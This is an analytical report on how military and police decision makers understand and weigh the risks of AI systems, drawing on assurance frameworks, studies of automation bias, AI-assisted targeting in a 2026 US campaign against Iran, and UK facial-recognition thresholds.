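Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia in 2023, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The *system card* they propose has six parts: a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. It asks who will use the system and for what, which uses the buyer prohibits, and why the assessors chose each performance measure. One group fills in the card and a different group judges it. The summary may use red, amber and green to mark sections of concern.

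Powell and Oswald designed the card partly in response to the shorter "model cards" that developers already publish, which often put claims and evidence in the same space. One official told them that people could just write down an opinion, so they provide separate guidance on what counts as evidence for each part. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable for each use. A brigade could have a complete card for the drone tool and still need someone to write the paragraph about this valley. Powell and Oswald also heard that some national security decision makers avoid the word "assurance" because it can give false confidence when nobody explains the residual risk properly.

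The US rules come closest to linking testing to decisions. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the consequences of possible errors, as well as the trained model's capabilities and limitations. Testers must also withhold one set of test data from the developers and include unfamiliar examples in it. The manual does not apply to generative AI, so it would cover a vehicle detector but not a language model that summarises patrol reports. Its parent rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), requires testers to work out what data each purchasing or programme decision needs and to time their reports to those decisions. Where possible, they must also quantify the risk to the soldiers who will use the system.

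In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E similarly commits to assessments that fit the context and timing of the decisions they inform, and promises to overhaul test policy and manuals. The decisions are mostly about design, purchase and fielding. Although the manual extends testing into a system's years of service, a report timed for a purchase may not cover a commander's later decision to deploy.

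### What senior officials asked for

These formats all reflect what assessors think decision makers need, but Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) asked decision makers directly for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned this second CETaS study to find out how analysts should report intelligence that comes partly from AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise. In the exercise, 16 senior officials from across government responded to a fictional election threat, using invented output from a plausible AI classifier.

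The 16 officials examined the AI output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All wanted a high level of assurance about the model's performance and integrity. A minority asked for technical detail, such as where the system had been used before and how it had been evaluated and trained. Everyone was uneasy about a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and wanted other sources to corroborate its output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would let its output trigger an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

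The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and those who had it led the conversation. Those without it were left out of parts of the discussion, and one said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials found it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and several wanted a briefing beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

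- PHIA should write guidance on how to describe the uncertainty in AI-based intelligence, and on when to mention that analysts used AI at all.
- Reports should come in layers, with a plain assessment on top and technical detail on request.
- The UK's training academy for intelligence assessment should find out what training analysts need.
- Decision makers and their staff should have basic briefings on AI and how experts assure it.
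- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI.
- The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence, while each organisation assesses whether a system suits a particular problem.

The exercise is useful evidence of what senior officials ask for, but it involved only 16 people and one scenario. The researchers also note that people may behave differently when watched. The exercise did not test whether the answers led to better decisions, and it excluded operational and tactical decisions, the kind a brigade commander makes. The researchers expected officials to demand less assurance once AI became familiar, so attitudes may have changed since then.

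Public documents give little sign of how far the government has followed this advice. PHIA's new guidance on explaining uncertainty, published in March 2025, a year after the study, does not mention AI. The government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques includes Powell and Oswald's system card, but this does not show that any agency has used it. The portfolio entry, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, acknowledges that the card requires expertise in several fields and depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share information.

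### Whether compression hides the uncertainty that matters

Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce the technical detail in stages. An analyst would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and summarise them as two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst would then combine those two into one rating of "statistical confidence" and use it to help choose the wording of the final report.

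A single rating may leave out information that the decision maker needs. Suppose two versions of the drone tool are both rated "moderate". The first has had only 50 trials, all in the valley and weather where it would be used. The second has had 3,000, all in summer, and it is now January. More trials of the same kind would help with the first version, so the commander might wait a week for them. They would not help with the second, so the commander would do better to restrict it or order a test in snow.

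According to the National Intelligence University, critics of confidence ratings in US intelligence argue that the ratings give a false sense of precision and misapply a tool that suits only statistics.

The usual solution is to report in layers. For the drone tool, the top layer would be the short statement to the commander. The next might be a page or two of results by season, terrain and type of vehicle, followed by the full assurance case and the test records. The commander could then read the statement in a minute, while the staff's data specialist could spend a day on the detail. Readers could also check the statement against the longer material. The analytical standards that PHIA (2025) sets for UK intelligence already require full references so that readers can trace a judgement to its evidence.

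However, layering helps only those readers who look for the detail. In the CETaS exercise only a minority asked for technical detail, and those who knew least about AI were probably the least able to tell what was missing. If the assessors put "not tested in snow" in the second layer, many commanders will never see it. An assessor can decide where each fact belongs by asking whether the commander might choose differently after learning it. The lack of snow trials belongs at the top because it could change the commander's choice, whereas the type of neural network almost certainly would not. Putting everything at the top would not be safer, because readers can miss a warning in an overlong safety case. One official also told Hughes and colleagues that too much detail about a tool might lead readers to give the tool more weight than other sources.

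PHIA's guidance shows that this can be done briefly. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analysts' confidence in their judgement, which they rate as high, moderate or low. A short statement with the rating gives the source of the remaining doubt, its effect on the judgement and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. PHIA wrote the guidance for intelligence in general, but it would distinguish the two versions of the drone tool in one line each: "moderate, because we have run only 50 trials; another week of testing would help" and "moderate, because we have never tested it in snow; more summer trials would not help".

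Assessors can't include a doubt they haven't noticed in either the statement or the layers. If nobody on the test team knows that the enemy has started parking guns in barns, that fact will be missing from the full record as well as the summary. The brigade's own staff may be the first to find out, so the short statement should also include a contact they can call.

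## What decision makers understand of the risk information they receive

A commander may misread the limits and doubts in an assessment even when assessors have put them all in the right place. A person is *informed* about a risk once they have read the statement about it, and *understands* the risk if they can use the statement to decide what to do in a situation it does not describe. A commander who can repeat that the drone tool finds 19 vehicles in 20 is informed, but does not understand the risk if they send a patrol through a snowy valley because the tool found nothing there.

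### Three questions for the commander

An assessor could check understanding by asking the commander three questions about the system and its planned use:

1. When will it fail?
2. What would that cost?
3. What finding would make you stop using it?

Good answers are specific. A commander could answer the first question with "It will miss guns under nets, and the alerts we do get will look as good as ever." "No AI is perfect" doesn't answer it, because the commander could have said that without reading anything. The third question is probably the hardest. A commander who cannot name any finding that would stop them has in effect already decided, and more evidence won't change the decision.

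The assessor could also describe a situation the briefing did not cover, such as a sudden drop in alerts, and ask what the commander would do next. A commander who understands the tool would have analysts check the unflagged scenes before moving anyone.

This test is a proposal rather than an established method. People can rehearse their answers, and someone who answers well at a desk may still trust the map too much during an attack. The test would identify commanders who don't know the map's limits, but would miss those who know them and ignore them.

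The right answers also depend on the person's job. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify each group that interacts with an AI system and analyse those interactions, to work out how much the group needs to understand to act responsibly. JSP 936 accepts that not everyone needs to know every aspect of a design. For the drone tool, the answers might look like this:

| Role | When it will fail | What that would cost | What should make them stop |
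|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Guns under nets; lorries that look military | A missed gun, or a false one on the map | A run of false flags of an unfamiliar kind |
| Artillery officer | When an analyst has confirmed a false flag | Civilian deaths | No second sighting of the target |
| Brigade commander | In snow, in the quiet valley, after an update | Troops sent the wrong way | Too many vehicles in the daily sample of unflagged scenes |
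| Contractor's engineer | On images unlike the training data | The same mistake in every brigade | Worse results on old footage after retraining |

The Ministry of Defence also requires any product made with the help of AI, such as a map or a report, to state that AI was used. If the product carries a high risk, whoever owns the risk of decisions based on it should have access to information about how the AI was developed, used and assured. Where secrecy or commercial rights rule out full visibility, the risk owner should, under the directive, have another way to reach sufficient understanding. For instance, a contractor that will not reveal how it trained the drone tool could let the army test it on the army's own images. An organisation would still need something like the three questions to find out whether a risk owner has understood the information provided.

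### How readers interpret probabilities

A fixed vocabulary for probability, like the one PHIA sets for UK intelligence, works only if readers give the words their official meaning. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what they took the UN climate panel's terms to mean. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than it should and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning.

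In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people online interpreted the terms that US intelligence agencies use for probability. When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. This rose to 66% when the sentence gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Other participants could click to open a table of definitions or hover over a term to see its range, but neither option helped much. This is a problem for layered reports, which also depend on readers looking things up. An assessor who writes "remote chance" should put "up to 5%" next to it, and still expect some readers to misjudge it.

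Officials who read intelligence every week may understand risk information better than the public does. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received them in words. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker estimators.

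Percentages can still mislead when a reader has to combine them, as in the two valleys. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians the medical version of that problem, asking how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. The physicians reached the right answer 10% of the time when they received percentages and 46% when they received counts of patients. The equivalent count for the quiet valley would be "of the next 2,093 alerts, about 95 will be real vehicles". Physicians interpret test results as part of their job, so they are probably a better guide to commanders than an online sample. Even with counts, more than half of their answers were wrong, which is a good reason for the assessor to do the calculation and give the commander the result.

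### Relying on AI too much or too little

*Over-reliance* is following a system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers call the corresponding tendencies automation bias and algorithm aversion. An overall accuracy score can hide which tendency a person has. Suppose an assessor gives two analysts the same mix of 50 true flags and 50 false ones. One confirms 48 of the true flags and 30 of the false ones. The other confirms 20 of the true flags and 2 of the false ones. Both make 68 correct decisions out of 100, but the first over-relies on the system and would mark many farm lorries as guns, while the second under-relies on it and would miss most of the guns.

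*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied both the tendency to reject AI advice and the tendency to over-rely on it, in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in images as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice they were told came from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Describing the adviser as more or less competent also affected the answers, so an assessor who calls a tool "highly reliable" may be changing how people use it.

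This pattern suggests that a half-hour briefing on AI could make a wary commander too trusting. The study does not establish this, because it measured what people already knew and did not train them. Its participants were also members of the public who would not have to answer for a mistake. A commander might be more careful, or more hurried.

*AI and the future of warfare* (2023) describes a survey in which Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems. The systems differed in whether they served tactical or strategic decisions and in whether a person oversaw them. The officers' trust depended on these details, and human oversight tended to raise it. These officers are much closer to the people who would approve an AI system in war, but the survey records what they say they would trust, not whether they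 would notice when a system wrongly flags something. Their preference for oversight is reassuring only if the person overseeing the system catches its mistakes.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, had people monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid, either alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced the number of times participants followed a wrong instruction from the aid, but not the number of times they missed a problem that the aid had failed to mention. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. If this carries over to the brigade, training would make analysts better at rejecting farm lorries that the tool flagged but not at finding guns that it missed. A second analyst might add less protection than the commander expects, unless the two look at the video separately.

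Explanations have a mixed record too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before they could rely on the AI, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. An army would also need to allow extra time for using them.

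Under-reliance on AI gets less attention than over-reliance. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that rushed evaluation causes it, because operators learn to distrust a model and bypass it in the field when nobody has mapped how it fails. They want the Pentagon to invest in training against both problems. They also warn that language models encourage deference because they present targets in fluent prose with precise coordinates. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, similarly calls for commanders to understand enough about AI to work with it and to challenge it.

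### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises the question of how much an approver can understand when decisions must be made quickly. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence with command and targeting. According to Kane and Chaudhry, staff used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

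The military presents this speed as an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes are inevitable.

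A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes an experimental allied control system that leads its operator through nine steps before releasing a weapon. A single approver following those steps at that rate would have less than ten seconds for each. But an army could give each target half an hour with about 21 approvers working at any moment, or 42 in total on twelve-hour shifts, which is well within the means of a large headquarters. The rate alone therefore does not show how long anyone spent on each target, especially as planners can prepare many targets before a war.

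In 86 seconds an approver can check that a target has a category, a location and a legal sign-off, but cannot find out who last confirmed that the building is still a barracks. An approver working at that pace depends on earlier work, and most needs to understand which checks other people have made and which they have skipped. In 2022, Gaetjens and colleagues called for research into what information people need for good judgement in such systems and how to convey it quickly. They also suggest that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best if a slower one fits better with how people ought to decide.

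Senior commanders can understand the total risk across many targets, which the approver of a single target cannot. Suppose one approved target in 1,000 is really a civilian site. Each approval then looks very safe, but there is a 63% chance of at least one such mistake among 1,000 targets, and an average of 13 mistakes among 13,000.

Decision makers can also decide in advance what finding would make them stop. Staff could pick 100 of the day's proposed targets at random and trace each record to its source. If 3% of all the records were out of date, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.3% were out of date, the chance would be only about 26%. Sampling can therefore reveal a neglected database but will probably miss a single bad record, so staff would still have to check every target in a built-up area individually.

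*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but no Pentagon official to give the other side. The witnesses' point is limited but sound, because approval controls a risk only if the approver has the time and information to refuse.

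### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike with two cruise missiles, and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, which is a finding about the attack rather than the software.

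O'Connor noted on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for the results.

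The fullest account of AI's part comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said:

- Military records still labelled the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
- Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day.
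- Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
- Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.
- Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's account but is not an official finding. A person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on the software's recommendation.

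AI's contribution is harder to determine. A team working by hand from the same outdated label might have chosen the same building. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. No AI was involved in 1988 when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, speed and misplaced confidence gave people less chance to catch an old mistake, but their accounts do not establish that a slower review would have caught it.

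### Whether good measurements make understanding unnecessary

JSP 936 requires each group to understand a system well enough for its role. It also accepts that even the people who design a machine-learning system often cannot explain why it reached a particular decision. Testers can still measure how well the system performs and how much risk it carries overall, and JSP 936 treats those measurements as enough to judge whether the system is effective and safe, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A commander might argue from this that anyone with good measurements has no need to understand how the model works, but the directive does not draw that conclusion.

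Much of this argument is right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. A brigade commander who studied the drone tool's neural network for a month would be no better at answering the three questions. The experiments on explanations also give little reason to think that explaining each flag would improve decisions.

However, this argument holds only if the tests measured the right thing. A vehicle detector can score 95% on images while the headquarters that uses it works from an outdated list of buildings. To detect that problem, testers would have to measure the whole process from the database to the approved target, including the people. A single score for a general-purpose model is even less useful. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between roughly 27% and 85% of short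 factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but a model's average across many tasks still would not show how reliable it is at choosing targets.

Conditions also change between tests. When the enemy first puts nets over its guns, the commander has no measurement to consult. Someone who knows that the tool recognises vehicles by their outlines can guess that nets will defeat it and stop relying on it that day, whereas the 95% figure alone gives no reason to stop. Making that guess requires no mathematics, only a few facts about which features the system uses and which assumptions it depends on. The equivalent fact about Maven, according to Bloomberg's account, is that it could pass on an outdated label as a recommendation.

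Finally, somebody has to keep measuring performance once the system is in use. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards if a decision was right, whether a human or a machine made it. Without these checks, he argues, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. A commander who wants to rely on measured performance alone should therefore ask who inspects the sites after the strikes and how soon the results come back.

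## Weighing the risk of using a system against the risk of not using it

A commander who knows when the drone tool fails still has to decide whether to use it. This is a *trade-off*, a choice in which every option carries a risk, including delay and the existing human method. Suppose that without the tool the brigade's analysts get through a third of the drone video and spot 90% of the vehicles in what they watch. They would find 30% of all the vehicles, half as many as the tool flags even after the enemy has put nets over its guns. The tool also produces false alarms, so these figures don't settle whether to use it. But comparing it with a perfect analyst would be misleading, because the brigade doesn't have one.

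The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 calls for a similar comparison. Because AI can behave in unpredictable and opaque ways, staff need to weigh the risk of adopting it against the risk of relying on existing technologies. Where an AI component carries a risk rated "major" or higher, they should record their reasons and get agreement at the appropriate level. The passage does not mention delay, although waiting six months for a better tool is another option with drawbacks.

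### Reducing a risk and deciding to take it

British safety law requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The armed forces usually express the same idea as *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Under *JSP 815 Element 4* (September 2026 edition), the Ministry of Defence's rules on risk assessments and safety cases, a risk is ALARP once the money, time and effort needed for any further control would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

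The word "grossly" tilts the test towards safety. Suppose a second analyst for flags near villages would cost £150,000 a year and prevent harm that officials value at £100,000. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the brigade would not hire the analyst. Under ALARP it would probably have to, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could refuse if the cost were £5 million. The Ministry of Defence's definition gives no ratio, so people have to judge where gross disproportion begins.

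The Ministry of Defence points out that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be high, as when people clear mines by hand. *Tolerability* therefore also depends on whether what the activity achieves is worth the remaining risk. The Ministry blurs this distinction a little by adding that a risk is tolerable "under most circumstances" when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, which is nearly the ALARP test again. Someone who read only that sentence might conclude that any risk is acceptable once reducing it further would take disproportionate effort or expense.

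The accompanying diagram divides risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable, and the boundaries may move with operating circumstances. The Ministry of Defence says that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". Even an unacceptable risk may be justified in exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or the saving of a life, but the duty to reduce it as far as practicable continues. In war, the brigade may be justified in using the drone tool with a larger remaining risk, but it must still apply an easy control such as a second sighting before firing. War also increases the drawbacks of controls, because a ten-minute wait for a second sighting that matters little in an exercise may matter a great deal when the guns are about to fire.

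### Whether to wait for another test

Urgency can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that the drone tool is unfit for the northern valley. The commander scores the possible outcomes in units of benefit and harm, with zero for carrying on without the tool. In a quiet month, a fit tool would gain 10 units and an unfit one would lose 60. When the brigade expects an attack, a fit tool would gain 30.

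| | Quiet month | Attack expected |
|---|---|---|
| Field the tool now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60 = +12 |
| Carry on without it | 0 | 0 |
| Run a perfect test, then field only a fit tool | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |
| What the test adds to the best choice without it | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of being unfit at which fielding breaks even | about 14% | about 33% |

In the quiet month, doing without the tool is better than fielding it now, and a perfect test would be worth up to 8 units. When an attack is expected, fielding the tool now is better than doing without it. A perfect test would add 12 units, so testing first is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 12. The last row shows the chance of the tool being unfit below which fielding it is better than doing without it. This is *g* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from a fit tool and *l* is the loss from an unfit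 one. A 20% chance is too high in the quiet month but low enough before an attack, so the tolerability boundary can move with the circumstances.

The commander could estimate the loss from delay by asking when the gains would arrive. If they arrive evenly over a 30-day campaign, each day of testing loses 0.8 of the expected 24 units. A perfect test is then worth running if it takes less than 15 days. Urgency limits how long the test can take, but makes a quick test more valuable than it would be in the quiet month.

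Real tests are sometimes wrong. A test that fails 80% of unfit tools and passes 90% of fit ones would add 4.8 units in the quiet month and 7.2 before an attack. If it failed only 15% of unfit tools, it would add nothing in either case, because the result would not change the decision. In the quiet month the tool would not be worth using even if it passed, and before an attack it would be worth using even if it failed.

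The commander can also use the tool within limits, an option missing from advice that offers only "field it" or "wait". Suppose that requiring a second sighting before firing cuts the gain to 6 in the quiet month and 18 before an attack, and cuts the loss to 15. Limited use would then be worth +1.8 in the quiet month, compared with −4 for full use. Before an attack it would be worth +11.4, almost as much as full use, and the worst outcome would be only a quarter as bad.

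### The American case for speed

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly called the Department of Defense, told its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy also tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". It calls for arrangements with suppliers that let the department deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

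There is a good case for much of this. Delay can lead to deaths, and a rule that causes delay without revealing anything about a system has no benefit to offset that harm. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". AI models also improve so quickly that a year of testing may leave soldiers with a worse model than the public has. Early use in field experiments produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, provided somebody collects it. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but agree that the Pentagon's removal of non-statutory barriers was long overdue.

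However, the strategy applies wartime urgency to the whole department, including staff paperwork as well as targeting, and the gain from speed is not 30 units in every office. Seven weeks later the United States was at war with Iran, so the assumption of wartime urgency was soon right for some commands. The instruction to accept the risks of imperfect alignment also applies generally, before anyone has evidence about a particular system. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but does not specifically require a count of errors.

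*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the memo treats speed and oversight as a zero-sum choice and turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The drone calculation supports part of this criticism, because a ten-day test before an attack would be worth the delay. Thirty days may be enough for a useful test of a model in one defined task, if the department has people ready to run it. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that it has them. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not add evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. The Pentagon had already cut its operational test office in 2025.

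The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives assurance a more prominent place, naming it as one of four pillars alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Defence and intelligence leaders had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, along with standard test methods. The memorandum's demanding definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions, where JSP 936 warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable.

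Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. They slightly overstate the first point, since the memorandum assigns named officials to produce the test methods. But writing a method is much less work than testing every new model, and the planned AI test range depends on future funding. The 30-day deadline they attribute to the memorandum comes from the January strategy; the memorandum calls for the most advanced models "without delay".

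Others disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz give separate and more favourable readings in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the text and doubts that the administration will carry out the accountability it promises.

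Results could settle some of this argument, but there are few so far. The January strategy required its main projects to give first demonstrations within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI was meant to speed adoption by building trust. The auditors found that the office in charge had problems with collaboration and staffing. If the 2022 plan was right, a shortage of assessors can slow adoption.

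### The match threshold for police face searches

British police have faced a similar trade-off over one setting in their facial recognition software. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a doorbell camera, can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, police run about 25,000 such searches a month. The software scores how alike two faces are and can leave out anyone who scores below a match threshold. A higher threshold returns fewer wrong people but misses more of the right ones.

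For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for images of 401 consenting people in a collection of about 180,000 photographs. The second column below covers searches for people who were in the collection, and the other columns cover searches for people who were not, so any match there is wrong.

| Match threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all searches | Searches for Black women | Searches for white women |
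|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced correct matches by 1.6 percentage points and removed more than nine-tenths of the wrong ones. Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 from earlier findings. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, that the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

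In the reply quoted by Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office does not dispute the reversal. Neither the Home Office nor the council would say which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at the police setting, the software returns the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. On the laboratory's images, that rate would require a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. The council's documents describe a significant loss of operational effectiveness. But these figures are for possible matches, and do not show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. No two thresholds in the table would produce such a large fall at the laboratory's rates, so police searches must differ from the test in some way. If police images are worse than the test images, the higher threshold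 probably discarded many correct matches, which would favour the reversal. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Many of the lost leads may therefore have been wrong, which would count against the reversal. Investigators could have estimated the share of lost leads that were right to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 where they could establish the answer.

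Not using the software also harms people, because some offenders stay unidentified. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes an earlier report in which the police inspectorate wanted forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing a case. The Home Office argues that human checks make the lower threshold safe enough. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

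A year later the inspectorate found that the checks the police had cited to defend the lower threshold did not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

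The decision could also have included changing the software, not just the threshold. Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. The laboratory tested version 5.5 because the police were using it, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes a newer version, 5.9, from the same supplier. The Home Office has since bought another company's algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between demographic groups.

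### Limits that the law sets

Some limits cannot be traded off in this way. If a use of the drone tool would be unlawful, the commander should rule it out before calculating anything. If it were only given a very low score, a large enough gain could still outweigh that score. JSP 936 requires teams to take legal advice at the start of an AI project and to tell the people concerned about any controls that keep its use lawful. Under the American strategy, the board similarly cannot waive requirements that Congress has put into statute.

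This objection is sound, but it rules out fewer trade-offs than it might seem to, because the law often requires them. The duty behind ALARP is a legal duty to compare risk with cost. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians outright, but it requires commanders attacking a military target to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. British public bodies must have "due regard" to equality, but that duty does not specify an acceptable rate of false matches.

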